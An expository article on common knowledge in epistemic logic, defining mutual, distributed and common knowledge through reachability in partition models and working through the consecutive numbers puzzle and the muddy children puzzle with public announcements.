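# Common knowledge among agents: its definition by reachability and why the infinite hierarchy matters

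## Knowledge as what holds in every state an agent cannot rule out

In logic, philosophy, game theory and computer science, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) introduces the idea with a class waiting for a lecture. Each student has learned privately that the lecturer will be late and may think that nobody else knows. Then one of them says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again."

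Each student learns from this that the other students know too, that they know she knows, and so on, but nobody in the room learns anything about the lecturer. Knowing what others know can greatly affect what people do. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a driver in a society where every driver knows and follows the rule about red and green lights. She still has no reason to feel safe unless she also knows that the others know and follow the rule.

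A precise definition of the difference between the class before the remark and the class after it needs only a set of states and, for each agent, a record of which states that agent cannot tell apart.

### States, cells and knowledge

A state, which philosophers usually call a possible world, is one complete way things might be, including what each agent has observed. Each agent, whether a person or a processor, has an indistinguishability relation, which links two states when the agent has the same information in both. Because linked states must match exactly in the agent's information, the relation sorts the states into groups that do not overlap. These groups are called the agent's cells, and together they form the agent's partition. The agent's information determines which cell contains the actual state, but not which state in that cell is the actual one.

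Agent i knows p, written K_i p, when p holds in every state that i cannot distinguish from the actual one. In other words, i can rule out every state in which p is false. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who published *Knowledge and Belief* in 1962.

A model with two agents and four states illustrates this. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) uses the partitions below as a counterexample about probabilities; the story about text messages is added here. A lecturer texts two students, Ann and Ben, if and only if the lecturer will be late. Ann's text always arrives. Ben's text reaches him through the north mast or the south mast, or gets lost. Let p be "the lecturer will be late", and write a for Ann and b for Ben.

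| State | What happens | Ann's cell | Ben's cell | K_a p | K_b p | K_a K_b p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Late; Ben's text arrives by the north mast | {α, β, γ} | {α, β} | yes | yes | no |
| β | Late; Ben's text arrives by the south mast | {α, β, γ} | {α, β} | yes | yes | no |
| γ | Late; Ben's text gets lost | {α, β, γ} | {γ, δ} | yes | no | no |
| δ | On time; no texts | {δ} | {γ, δ} | no | no | no |

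As a graph, with each line carrying the names of those who cannot tell its two ends apart, the model looks like this (Ann's link between α and γ follows from the other two, so the drawing omits it):

```
α ──Ann, Ben── β ──Ann── γ ──Ben── δ
```

Suppose the actual state is α. Ann has received her text, which leaves α, β and γ open to her. The lecturer is late in all three, so K_a p holds. Ben has received his text too, which leaves him with α and β, so K_b p also holds. K_a K_b p requires Ben to know p in every state in Ann's cell. He knows it in α and β but not in γ, where his text went missing and he cannot rule out that the lecturer is on time. So Ann and Ben both know that the lecturer will be late, but Ann does not know that Ben knows.

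Ben can rule out γ at α, but this does not change what Ann knows, which depends only on her own information. The order of the operators also matters. K_b K_a p does hold at α, because Ann knows p in both states that Ben considers possible.

States α and γ agree about the lecturer and differ only in what Ben has learned, and the model needs both. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point with a man who is running late for a job interview and leaves a message asking a friend to warn the interviewer. He knows he is late but cannot tell whether the warning got through, so the model must contain one state in which the interviewer knows he is late and another, with the same outward facts, in which she does not.

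To evaluate K_a K_b p, we assume that Ann knows what Ben's cells are. Aumann argues that this assumption involves no loss of generality, because the full description of a state already includes how each person gets information. So if Ann is unsure whether Ben owns a phone, the modeller adds states in which he does not. This may make the set of states large, but the definition of K_i does not change.

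### What everyone knows, and what the group could work out

"The group knows p" could mean that p is common knowledge, mutual knowledge or distributed knowledge, in order from strongest to weakest. Mutual knowledge, written E p, means that every member knows p. Distributed knowledge, D p, means that someone who had all the members' information together would know p. In terms of the graph, E p holds at a state when p holds in every state that at least one member cannot tell apart from it, which corresponds to the union of the members' relations. D p uses the intersection, so p need only hold in the states that no member can tell apart from the actual one. E p is the stronger condition because it requires p to hold in more states.

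At α, the union of the two cells is {α, β, γ}. The lecturer is late in all three states, so E p holds. At γ, the union is all four states. The lecturer is not late at δ, so E p fails. The intersection of the two cells at γ is {γ}, so D p holds.

That last result is not very informative, since Ann already knows p at γ. A better example is q, "Ben's text got lost", which is true only at γ. Ann does not know q, because for all she can tell the text arrived. Ben does not know it either, because for all he can tell the lecturer never sent one. Ann's information (the lecturer is late, so there was a text) and Ben's (no text came) together leave only γ, so D q holds there although neither of them knows q. Distributed knowledge therefore cannot be defined as "somebody in the group knows". At α the intersection is {α, β}, so the two students cannot work out which mast carried the message even by pooling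 their information.

van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe distributed knowledge as the knowledge that would emerge if the members could talk to each other. For facts like q this is right. For facts about the members' own knowledge it can mislead. "Ben's text got lost and Ann does not know it" is distributed knowledge at γ, yet it stops being true as soon as Ben tells her. The safer reading is the one with an outside observer who has everybody's information and keeps quiet.

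How much E and D differ depends on the setting. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, consider processors whose knowledge depends entirely on the contents of one shared memory. These processors all have the same cells, so the union of their cells equals the intersection, and everyone knows whatever is distributed knowledge. When processors each have a private memory and communicate over a network, E and D differ, as they do for Ann and Ben.

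### From a running system to a set of states

In a small example with four states, one can write the cells down by hand. For a computer network, or any group that acts over time, Halpern and Moses derive them from each processor's history. A run is one complete execution of the system, from time 0 onwards. A point is a run together with a time, and points serve as the states. At each point every processor has a local history, which consists of its initial state and the messages it has sent and received so far, in order. If the processor has a clock, the history also includes the clock's readings and the time of each message. Two points are indistinguishable to a processor when its history is the same at both. K_i, E and D then apply as before.

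The system is the set of all its possible runs, so what an agent knows in one run depends on which other runs are possible. Assumptions about reliability help determine which runs those are. Suppose a processor with a clock sends a message at time 0, and delivery always takes one second. At time 2 the processor knows that the message has arrived, even without an acknowledgement, because the message has arrived at every point where the processor has the same history. If the system also includes a single run in which the message is lost, the sender no longer knows at time 2 that the message arrived, even in the runs where it did, because its history is the same in all of them.

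The same example shows why the states have to be points rather than whole runs. If the sender has no clock, delivery is reliable, and nothing comes back, then the sender's history at time 2 is the same as its history half a second after sending, when the message was still in transit. The sender cannot tell these two moments of the same run apart, so at time 2 it does not know that the message has arrived.

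The modeller must still choose how much of a processor's history counts. Halpern and Moses allow any "view" that is a function of the history. If the view is the complete history, a processor never forgets that it once knew something. If the view is only the processor's current internal state, it may forget, since two different pasts can lead to the same state. Halpern and Moses favour the complete history for proving that a task is impossible because it makes the finest distinctions. If processors cannot do the task using everything they have observed, they cannot do it using less.

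Under either choice, the designer or analyst ascribes the knowledge from outside. The processor need not compute anything or be able to answer questions about what it knows. Fagin and colleagues are willing to ascribe knowledge even to wires. This departs from some everyday uses of "know", but it fits well enough with an engineer's remark that the sender "knows" the packet arrived and can safely delete its copy.

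### What the definition takes for granted

Modeling knowledge with partitions gives it a fixed set of properties, which logicians call S5. Anything an agent knows is true. An agent who knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q. Agents know whatever holds in every state of the model. An agent who knows something knows that she knows it (positive introspection), and an agent who does not know something knows that she does not (negative introspection). At γ, for example, Ben does not know that the lecturer will be late. He lacks that knowledge in both of the states he cannot rule out, so he knows that he lacks it.

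D also has all of these properties, but E does not. At α everyone knows that the lecturer will be late, but not everyone knows that everyone knows it, because Ann does not know that Ben knows it.

Negative introspection has drawn the clearest objection of any property of individual knowledge. Uzquiano's *Epistemic Logic* illustrates the objection with a mistaken belief. Suppose the lecturer is on time, but Ben has misread an old text and thinks he knows that the lecturer will be late. He does not know this, because it is false, but he also does not know that he does not know it. Hintikka rejected the principle and settled on a weaker logic, S4, which keeps the other properties. Without negative introspection, an agent's open states need not form a partition.

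This objection to S5 seems serious for human knowledge but weak when the agent is a processor whose information is a record of messages. Two states belong to the same cell exactly when the processor has the same record in both, so the records partition the states without any further assumption. The definition does not allow for a processor that misreads its own record.

The other idealisation, called logical omniscience, is that agents in these models know all the logical consequences of what they know. This is unrealistic for machines as well as people. A processor that stores the product of two large primes counts as knowing both primes, even if it would need centuries to find them. Uzquiano mentions two ways to live with this. K_i can describe an ideal reasoner, or it can describe implicit knowledge, meaning what follows from an agent's information whether or not the agent has drawn the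 conclusion. Neither reading makes the property true of ordinary knowers. This matters little for impossibility results, because if even perfect reasoners lack the knowledge that some action requires, slower ones will hardly do better. But when a proof shows that agents *can* work something out, one has to ask whether real agents would manage the reasoning.

### Where the idea came from

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that two men rowing a boat keep together by a convention, although neither has promised the other anything. He thought such conventions arise when a sense of common interest is "mutually express'd, and is known to both". Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) came closer to the endless regress with the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store, where each has to think about where the other will expect to be expected.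 Neither writer defined the concept. The sociologist Morris Friedell did so in *On the structure of shared awareness* (1969), which began as a 1967 technical report. It treats sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks ..." algebraically and defines a notion of "common opinion". David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) supplied the term "common knowledge" and the first full philosophical analysis, though Lewis framed the analysis in terms of reasons to believe and later called the term unfortunate. Stephen Schiffer defined the concept in the notation of epistemic logic in 1972, and Aumann independently gave the version with partitions in 1976. Halpern and Moses brought it into distributed computing with a 1984 conference paper, the first version of their 1990 article. Fagin and colleagues say Lewis came first, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Friedell with the first mathematical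 analysis. Friedell's report predates Lewis's book by two years.

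## From "everyone knows" to common knowledge: levels and paths

When Ben's text arrives by the north mast, he and Ann both know that the lecturer will be late, but Ann does not know that Ben knows, so they have the first level of mutual knowledge but not the second. To count levels, let E p mean "everyone knows p", let E^0 p be p, and let E^(k+1) p be E(E^k p). Then E^1 p is E p, E^2 p means that everyone knows that everyone knows p, and E^k p prefixes p with k copies of "everyone knows that". Common knowledge, C p, holds when E^k p holds for every k ≥ 1.

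Each level combines many statements about individuals. Between two agents, E^2 p is the conjunction of K_a K_a p, K_a K_b p, K_b K_a p and K_b K_b p. With n agents, E^k p amounts to n^k such statements. For three agents and k = 10, that is 59,049 statements. Many are redundant, since K_a K_a p adds nothing to K_a p, but 1,536 remain after removing every statement in which an agent knows that she herself knows something.

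Because anything an agent knows is true, E^(k+1) p implies E^k p, and C p implies E^k p for every k. Halpern and Moses order the notions of group knowledge from strongest to weakest: C p, the levels of E from high to low, "someone knows p", D p, and p. The notions from C p down to D p coincide for processors that share one memory, but all the notions are distinct for processors with separate memories on a network.

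### Counting steps instead of sentences

Checking a level on the graph of states is much quicker than going through the sentences. A state is reachable from s in k steps if a chain of k links leads from s to it, where each link joins two states that some member of the group cannot tell apart. Different links may belong to different members. E^k p holds at s exactly when p holds at every state reachable from s in k steps.

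The proof is by induction on k. For k = 1, the claim follows from the definition of E p, since the states one step from s are those that some member cannot tell apart from s. Suppose the claim is true for k. Since E^(k+1) p is E(E^k p), applying the first case to E^k p shows that E^(k+1) p holds at s exactly when E^k p holds at every state t one step from s. By the supposition, E^k p holds at t exactly when p holds at every state k steps from t. The paths of k + 1 steps from s are exactly those that take one step to some t and then k steps from t, so E^(k+1) p holds at s exactly when p holds at every state k + 1 steps from s.

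C p requires E^k p for every k, so it holds at s exactly when p holds at every state reachable from s in any finite number of steps, that is, throughout the component of s. Fagin and colleagues point out that the induction works for any relations the agents may have, including those that represent belief, even if the relations do not sort the states into cells.

C p is defined by an infinite list of conditions, but finite paths are enough to test it. Each condition is E^k p for some finite k, and C p fails only if at least one of them fails. By the theorem, if E^k p fails, there is a path of k steps to a state where p is false. So whenever common knowledge is missing, a single finite path proves it.

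In a finite model there is also a limit on how long the path can be. Fagin and colleagues describe a game with three cards, A, B and C, in which two players get one card each and the third stays face down. Write (A,B) for the deal in which player 1 has A and player 2 has B. Each player sees only her own card, so the six possible deals form a ring:

```
(A,B) ──1── (A,C) ──2── (B,C) ──1── (B,A) ──2── (C,A) ──1── (C,B) ──2── back to (A,B)
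```

Any two deals on the ring are at most three steps apart, so in this game three levels of mutual knowledge of a fact amount to common knowledge of it. Two levels are not enough. At (A,B), for example, there are exactly two levels of mutual knowledge that the deal is not (B,A), because (B,A) is three steps away. In any component with N states, N − 1 levels are enough.

The ring also shows why a model must include states that an agent has already ruled out. At (A,B), player 1 sees card A, so she knows the deal is not (B,C). But she cannot rule out (A,C), and at (A,C) player 2 cannot rule out (B,C). Without (B,C) in the model, we could not work out what player 1 knows about player 2's knowledge.

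### Two consecutive numbers

With infinitely many states, there may be no number of levels that is always enough. The standard example is a puzzle that van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2015) explain in *One Hundred Prisoners and a Light Bulb*. A speaker tells Anne and Bill (not the Ann and Ben of the text messages) that each will get a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and that the two numbers differ by one. The speaker then whispers one number to each.

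Much of the literature calls the puzzle the Conway paradox, after the mathematician John Conway, but *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) reports that this attribution was a mistake and traces the puzzle to a 1953 book by J. E. Littlewood. In Littlewood's version, a referee draws a card with consecutive numbers on its two sides, starting from 1 and 2, and holds it up between two players so that each sees one side. Either player may veto the round. If nobody does, the player who sees the higher number wins. A player who sees 1 must lose, so she vetoes. A player who sees 2 knows that the other side shows 1 or 3. If it shows 1, her opponent vetoes, and if it shows 3, she would lose, so she vetoes herself. The same reasoning applies to each higher number in turn, so somebody vetoes every round, however high the numbers are.

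Write (4,3) for the state in which Anne has 4 and Bill has 3. Anne cannot tell this state from (4,5), and Bill cannot tell it from (2,3). Linking all the states in this way produces two separate chains, each with a first state and no last one:

```
(0,1) ──Bill── (2,1) ──Anne── (2,3) ──Bill── (4,3) ──Anne── (4,5) ──Bill── ...

(1,0) ──Anne── (1,2) ──Bill── (3,2) ──Anne── (3,4) ──Bill── (5,4) ──Anne── ...
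```

Suppose the actual state is (4,3), and let p be "nobody has 0". Anne and Bill both know p, because neither 4 nor 3 is next to 0. Each also knows that the other knows it. Anne thinks Bill has 3 or 5, and with either number he would know p. Bill thinks Anne has 2 or 4, and with either number she would know p. So E^2 p holds.

The third level fails because of the path (4,3), (2,3), (2,1), (0,1). Bill has 3, so he cannot rule out that Anne has 2. If she had 2, she could not rule out that Bill has 1. And if he had 1, he could not rule out that Anne has 0. The links belong to Bill, Anne and Bill in that order, so it is false at (4,3) that Bill knows that Anne knows that Bill knows that nobody has 0. This is the only false statement among the eight that make up E^3 p.

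| Actual state | Steps to (0,1) | How far "nobody has 0" is known |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 0 | It is false |
| (2,1) | 1 | It is true; Anne knows it, Bill does not |
| (2,3) | 2 | Both know it, but Anne does not know that Bill does |
| (4,3) | 3 | Two levels |
| (1000,999) | 999 | 998 levels |

On this chain, the number of steps to (0,1) is the smaller of the two numbers. At (1000,999), Anne and Bill have 998 levels of mutual knowledge that neither has 0, but they do not have common knowledge of it.

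Each link in the path to (0,1) is a doubt that somebody would have if the state before it were actual, and only the first link is a doubt that Anne or Bill really has. The path therefore exists even though Anne has 1,000, Bill has 999, and neither takes (0,1) seriously as a description of the actual situation. The other half of the result may be unrealistic, because nobody can follow 998 nested clauses. Anne and Bill have all those levels only in the idealised sense in which agents know whatever follows from their information.

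"Anne's number is even", on the other hand, is common knowledge at (4,3). Each link keeps one of the two numbers and changes the other by two, so no path can turn an even number into an odd one. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a study of the logic of lying, uses the same model and says that on one of its two chains it is common knowledge that Anne's number is odd and Bill's is even, and on the other the reverse. Anne and Bill have this common knowledge without ever having discussed odd and even numbers, because it follows from the rule that the numbers differ by one, together with what each has heard.

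In general, if the nearest state where a fact fails is d steps from the actual state, and d is at least 1, the group has exactly d − 1 levels of mutual knowledge of the fact. If no path leads to such a state, the fact is common knowledge. At (4,3), for example, "both numbers are below a million" first fails at (1000000,999999), which is 999,996 steps away, so Anne and Bill have 999,995 levels of mutual knowledge of it. The chain eventually passes any upper limit on their numbers, so no such limit is ever common knowledge.

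*Invariance and Expressiveness* (Otto, 2026) describes the standard tool for studying whether a finite formula made from p, K_a and K_b could replace C p, a game that compares two states. In each round, the first player moves along a link from one of the two states, and the second player must answer by moving along a link of the same agent from the other. The second player loses once a basic fact is true at one current state and false at the other. If she can survive m rounds, no formula with at most m nested operators is true at one starting state and false at the other.

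If p is the only basic fact, we can compare (1000,999) with a one-state model where p is true and therefore common knowledge. Every state has a link to itself, so the second player can always answer by staying where she is. She loses only when the first player reaches (0,1), which takes 999 moves. So no formula with 998 or fewer nested operators can distinguish (1000,999), where p is not common knowledge, from the single state, where it is. The same argument works for any larger number if the game starts further along the chain. Logicians therefore add C to the language as a separate operator. They often define it as a fixed point, a solution of the equation X = E(p and X).

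### Closing the relation under paths

Each agent's indistinguishability relation is transitive. If Anne cannot tell s from t and cannot tell t from u, she cannot tell s from u. The union of the agents' relations is usually not transitive. Bill links (4,3) to (2,3), and Anne links (2,3) to (2,1). Both numbers differ between (4,3) and (2,1), so each agent can tell those two states apart and no single link joins them. E depends only on the states one step away in the union, which is why everyone can know something without everyone knowing that everyone knows it.

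The remedy is the transitive closure of the union, which links two states directly exactly when a finite path connects them. Some authors start from this kind of closure and do not mention levels. In *Learning What Others Know*, Baltag and Smets (2021) define C p as the truth of p in every state linked to the actual one by the reflexive-transitive closure of the union. Yagi and Nishimura (2021) write the same closure out as a finite chain of states and agents in *Logical Obstruction to Set Agreement Tasks for Superset-Closed Adversaries*, where they use the logic of knowledge to prove that processors cannot solve certain tasks. By the theorem above, these definitions agree with the infinite list.

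The union is already transitive when all the agents have the same cells, as the processors with one shared memory do. A single step then reaches the whole component, so whatever everyone knows is common knowledge.

Paths can be reversed and joined end to end, so the components divide up the states just as one agent's cells do. Halpern and Moses conclude that C has all the S5 properties of individual knowledge, but E does not. The group's common knowledge is what one imaginary agent would know if that agent could tell two states apart only when no path connects them.

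A fact is therefore common knowledge either everywhere in a component or nowhere in it. Anne and Bill have the same common knowledge at (1000,999) as at (4,3), despite the hundreds of extra levels of "everyone knows". Negative introspection also holds for common knowledge, so at (1000,999) it is common knowledge that "nobody has 0" is not common knowledge.

The word "reflexive" in Baltag and Smets's definition matters for belief but not for knowledge, where every state already has a link to itself. Beliefs can be false, and *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* represents a false belief by a state with no link to itself, because the believer has wrongly ruled out the actual state.

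Suppose a prankster tells Ann and Ben together that the lecturer will be late, and both believe it, although the lecturer is on time. From the actual state, both agents' links lead only to a state in which the lecturer is late, and from there only back to that same state. Every path of one or more steps from the actual state therefore ends there. So everyone believes that the lecturer will be late, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on, even though it is false.

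The reflexive closure also counts the path of zero steps, so the actual state would have to pass the test too, and it does not. The operator means "commonly believed and also true" with the reflexive closure, and just "commonly believed" without it. The second meaning seems better for belief, since a group can share a false belief just as a person can hold one.

### Larger groups and the modeller's assumptions

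Adding an agent to a group can destroy common knowledge but never create it, because the new agent's links are added to the existing ones. Every state that was reachable before is still reachable, and others may become reachable too.

Suppose Cath joins Anne and Bill. She has heard that the numbers differ by one, but nobody has whispered a number to her, so she cannot tell any two states apart. Her links join the two chains, and "Anne's number is even" stops being common knowledge. Only facts that hold in every state, such as the rule that the numbers differ by one, are common knowledge among the three. If the speaker had shown Cath both numbers while Anne and Bill looked on, she would link each state only to itself, and everything that was common knowledge between Anne and Bill would be common knowledge among all three.

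Distributed knowledge, by contrast, never shrinks as people join a group, because it depends on the intersection of the members' relations, which can only get smaller. Baltag and Smets have an axiom for this, under which a larger group has distributed knowledge of everything that a smaller group within it does.

The other consequence is that a fact that holds in every state of the model is common knowledge everywhere, because no path can lead to a state where it fails. Baltag and Smets give an example with three agents and four basic facts, at least one of which is true in each state. It is common knowledge that at least one of them is true, even at a state where nobody knows which.

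Halpern and Moses observe that whatever is true at every point of a system is common knowledge among its processors, even if they observe nothing. For example, if a system contains only runs in which every message arrives, then it is common knowledge that messages arrive.

So a modeller who includes only states where an assumption holds also makes that assumption common knowledge, even if she didn't mean to. Fagin and colleagues also use the term more informally, for any fact that holds in every state of the model, even if the formal language can't express it. Two examples are that Anne and Bill can both hear the speaker and that no natural number comes before 0. In *Knowing-Value Logic with Successor Arithmetic*, Wang (2026) makes the second fact an explicit axiom to solve the puzzle formally, because the reasoning depends on both players knowing it.

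Van Ditmarsch and Kooi set up their scenario to justify these assumptions. The speaker addresses Anne and Bill together instead of sending each of them written instructions. The three sit around a table, where each player can see the speaker lean over and whisper to the other.

Suppose Anne wrongly suspects that Bill missed the rule about consecutive numbers. The model now needs extra states in which he missed it. At (4,3), Anne cannot rule out that Bill has 3 and missed the rule. In that state, Bill could not rule out that Anne has 7. Two steps therefore lead to a state where Anne's number is odd and the numbers do not differ by one. Anne and Bill both still know that her number is even, but her false suspicion has reduced their mutual knowledge of this from every level to only the first.

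The larger model also has built-in assumptions, such as that Bill either heard the whole rule or missed it altogether. The modeller can relax any one of these by adding states, but some assumptions will always remain, and no model can establish that the people it describes really share them. If the modeller adds states and keeps the old states and links, every old path survives, so a fact that was not common knowledge before is still not common knowledge. For example, "Nobody has 0" fails at the third level at (4,3) whatever Anne suspects about Bill's hearing. But a fact that was common knowledge may no longer be, as happened with "Anne's number is even".

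## What a public announcement changes: the muddy children puzzle

The class already knew the lecturer would be late when the student said so. In the muddy children puzzle, a similar remark lets children work out something new about themselves. Some children have been playing outside, and k of them have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except her own. Their father tells them all, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks repeatedly whether any of them knows if her own forehead is muddy. The children answer at the same time, always tell the truth and reason perfectly.

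They all say "no" to the first k − 1 questions, and then the muddy children say "yes" to question k. The proof is by induction. If k = 1, the muddy child sees no mud, so she must be the one the father means, and she says "yes" at once. Now suppose the claim is true for k muddy children, and let there be k + 1. Each muddy child sees k muddy foreheads. If she were clean, those k children would say "yes" to question k. Until then she cannot rule out that she is clean, so she says "no". When they say "no" to question k, she concludes that she is muddy and says "yes" to the next question. The clean children find out one question after the muddy ones, as van Ditmarsch notes, because they infer from the muddy children's "yes" that they can already see all the mud.

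When k is 2 or more, every child can see mud before the father speaks, so he tells them something they all know. Yet without his statement, they would answer "no" to every question. *Introduction and Overview*, the first chapter of the book by Fagin and colleagues, proves this by induction on the number of questions. At the first question, a child cannot tell the actual state from the one that differs only in whether her own forehead is muddy, so everyone says "no" wherever the mud is. Since this answer was certain, nobody learns anything from it. The children therefore know no more at the second question than at the first, and the same goes for every later question.

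### Deleting corners of a cube

Take three children, Alice, Bob and Charlie, and write each state as three digits in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. In 011, for example, only Alice is clean. Before the father speaks, there are eight states:

```
            111
         /   |   \
      /      |      \
   110      101      011
    |  \   /   \   /  |
    |    X       X    |
    |  /   \   /   \  |
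   100      010      001
      \      |      /
         \   |   /
            000
```

Each line joins two states that differ only in one child's digit, and that child cannot tell them apart. For example, a line joins 111 and 011 because Alice cannot see her own forehead. The eight states are the corners of a cube and the lines are its edges. The two X's are only places where lines cross. With n children, the model is an n-dimensional cube with 2^n corners.

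Suppose all three children are muddy, and let p be "at least one child is muddy". The only state where p is false is 000, which is three steps from 111, so by the distance rule the children have two levels of mutual knowledge of p but not three. One path from 111 to 000 goes through 011 and 001. Alice cannot rule out that she is clean. If she were, Bob could not rule out that he was clean too, and if they were both clean, Charlie could not rule out that all three were. So Alice does not know that Bob knows that Charlie knows p, even though each child sees two muddy faces.

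To model a public announcement, we delete every state in which the announced sentence is false and keep the rest of the model unchanged. The father's statement deletes 000. Since p is true in all seven remaining states, p is now common knowledge. *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of the same book, adds that 000 can stay in the model if we remove its links to the other states, since it was reachable from them only through those links.

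Once 000 is ruled out, the children's answers become informative. At 001, Charlie would see two clean foreheads and know that he was the muddy one, so he would say "yes" to the first question. When everyone says "no", that rules out 001 and, by the same reasoning, 010 and 100.

| Event | States it deletes | States that remain | What is now common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The father's statement | 000 | The other seven | At least one child is muddy |
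| "No" to the first question | 100, 010, 001 | 110, 101, 011, 111 | At least two are muddy |
| "No" to the second question | 110, 101, 011 | 111 | All three are muddy |
| "Yes" to the third question | None | 111 | Nothing new |

Without the father's statement, the questions are useless, because at every corner of the full cube each child has a link to another corner where her forehead is different. "Nobody knows whether she is muddy" is therefore true at all eight corners, and announcing it deletes no corners. The father could have ended the puzzle sooner by saying that an odd number of children were muddy. Only 111, 100, 010 and 001 would then remain, and since no two of these differ in just one digit, every child would say "yes" to the first question.

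Some older versions of the puzzle have no father. Van Ditmarsch finds a possible ancestor in an 1823 note on a French parlour game in which players blacken each other's faces. A clearer source is Maurice Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations* (1942), where three philosophers wake up with painted faces and laugh at each other until one realises his own face is painted. Littlewood tells the same story about three ladies in a railway carriage.

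In these versions, the laughter replaces the father's statement. It shows everyone that each of the three can see a dirty face. This is false at 000, and also at 100, 010 and 001, where the one dirty person sees only clean faces. So the laughter eliminates the same four states as the father's statement and the first round of "no" combined. Van Ditmarsch points out that the older versions don't explain why only one of three equally clever people works out that their own face is dirty. When all three have to answer the same question at the same time, they all work it out at once.

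### Telling everyone together

Suppose instead that the father takes each child aside, without the others noticing, and tells them that at least one child is muddy. If only one child is muddy, this helps her, because she did not know it before. If two or more are muddy, it doesn't help any of them. When Alice and Bob are muddy, for example, Alice needs to know that Bob would have known p even if her own forehead were clean. She can't learn this from her private talk with the father, because she doesn't find out what Bob has heard.

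Van Ditmarsch describes an intermediate case, adapted from a story by Moses, Dolev and Halpern. The father promises each child an envelope containing the information. The children trust him, but they don't know when the envelopes will come. Suppose Alice and Bob are muddy and everyone gets an envelope before the first question. Bob says "no". Alice cannot tell whether he said so because he sees mud on her or because his envelope had not come yet. The same doubt remains after every later question, so neither of them ever says "yes", even though all the children have the information and know that everyone will get it eventually.

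Halpern and Moses explain what happens when the father announces p to the whole group. Each child knows p and knows that he announced it publicly. If it is already common knowledge that everyone knows whatever he announces publicly, then each child knows that all of them know p, knows that all of them know this, and so on. The children reach all these levels of knowledge at once because they all recognise the situation they are in, so they do not have to work through the levels one at a time, which might take for ever.

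Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), reached a similar idea from ordinary conversation. A woman asks a friend, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" That morning they had both read that it was *A Day at the Races*. The newspaper's late edition corrected this to *Monkey Business*, and the friend circled the correction. She later saw the circle, but he does not know this. So she knows that he knows which film is on, but he will probably still think she means *A Day at the Races*. Clark and Marshall then build cases with more levels of knowledge in which the question can still be misunderstood, and show how to keep adding levels indefinitely.

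This leads to what they call the mutual knowledge paradox. The speaker seems to need to check infinitely many levels, each of which takes some time, but people choose phrases like "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" in a few seconds. People might check only a few levels and repair any misunderstanding afterwards. Or they might look for copresence, an occasion when they were together with each other and with the thing in question. If the two friends had read the correction side by side, she could rely on that one event instead of a list of levels.

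The father creates copresence when he gathers the children and speaks to them together. Clark and Marshall's other basis for common knowledge is membership in a community. Licensed drivers, for example, can assume that they all know what a red light means, even if they have never met. Halpern and Moses compare this to information that a designer puts into processors before they join a network. Copresence is harder to reproduce in a network, because processors that communicate by messages are never gathered together as the children are.

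### What the children must already have in common

The father's statement makes p common knowledge only because the children already have a lot of common knowledge. With three muddy children, suppose Alice considers it possible that Bob considers it possible that Charlie missed the father's statement. Then she cannot say "yes" to the third question, even if Charlie heard it and Bob knows he did. The same is true of doubts about whether Charlie is truthful, can see the others or can follow the reasoning. Fagin and colleagues calculate that with k muddy children, everyone must know that everyone knows, k − 1 times over, that they all have these abilities and all heard the father. Most people who hear the puzzle assume that all this is common knowledge.

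*Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) makes explicit that the standard solution takes the cube itself, with these assumptions built in, to be common knowledge. If everyone knew that Alice was blind, the cube would be the wrong model because she would have more links. At 111, for example, she could not rule out 100.

Van Ditmarsch shows that one untruthful answer can lead the other children to false conclusions. Suppose only Alice is muddy, but she says "no" to the first question when she should say "yes". Bob and Charlie take this to mean that she can see mud. Each of them sees that the other is clean and concludes that he must be muddy himself, so both wrongly say "yes" to the second question.

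The solution also depends on the children answering at the same time. Suppose all three are muddy, and they answer the first question in the order Alice, Bob, Charlie, each hearing the earlier answers. After the father's statement, Alice's "no" deletes 100, the only state where she would have known. Bob's "no" then deletes 010 and 110. Charlie is muddy in all four remaining states, so he says "yes" to the first question. Because he would say "yes" in any of them, Alice and Bob learn nothing from his answer and never find out whether they are muddy.

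Another of van Ditmarsch's variants illustrates the same point. After making his statement, the father empties a bucket of water over Alice. Everyone now knows that she is clean, so she says "yes" to the first question whatever she sees on the others. If only Alice and Bob were muddy, Bob can't work out whether he is muddy, because he needed an answer from Alice that depended on what she saw on his forehead. If only Bob and Charlie were muddy, they can still learn from each other's "no", and both say "yes" to the second question. From this Alice learns that she was clean before her father soaked her.

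### Announcements that stop being true

A truthful public announcement of a plain fact about mud makes that fact common knowledge, because deleting states does not change who is muddy in those that remain. Announcing a sentence about knowledge can fail to make it common knowledge. For example, "Ben's text got lost and Ann does not know it" becomes false once Ben tells Ann, so it cannot be common knowledge. The same happens whenever someone tells you "p is true and you do not know it" and p is a plain fact.

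*The Secret of My Success* (Kooi and Ditmarsch, 2006) calls a sentence successful if it always becomes common knowledge after it is announced. *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (Holliday and Icard) calls a sentence successful if, wherever it is true, it remains true after we delete all the states where it was false. These definitions agree because the sentence was true in every state that survives the deletion. If it always stays true, it is now true in the whole model and therefore common knowledge. The sentence "p is true and you do not know it", which logicians call a Moore sentence, never remains true after it is announced, so Holliday and Icard call it self-refuting.

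Each time the muddy children all say "no", they in effect announce "nobody knows whether she is muddy", which is another unsuccessful sentence. At 111, this sentence is still true after the first round, but no child knows that it is. Alice, for example, cannot rule out 011, where Bob and Charlie would by now have worked out that they are muddy. After the second round the sentence is false, because all three children know whether they are muddy. Each round of "no" answers does, however, make it common knowledge that nobody knew when they answered. This is enough for the puzzle, since the children reason from what the others knew at the time of each question.

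### How many levels the children need

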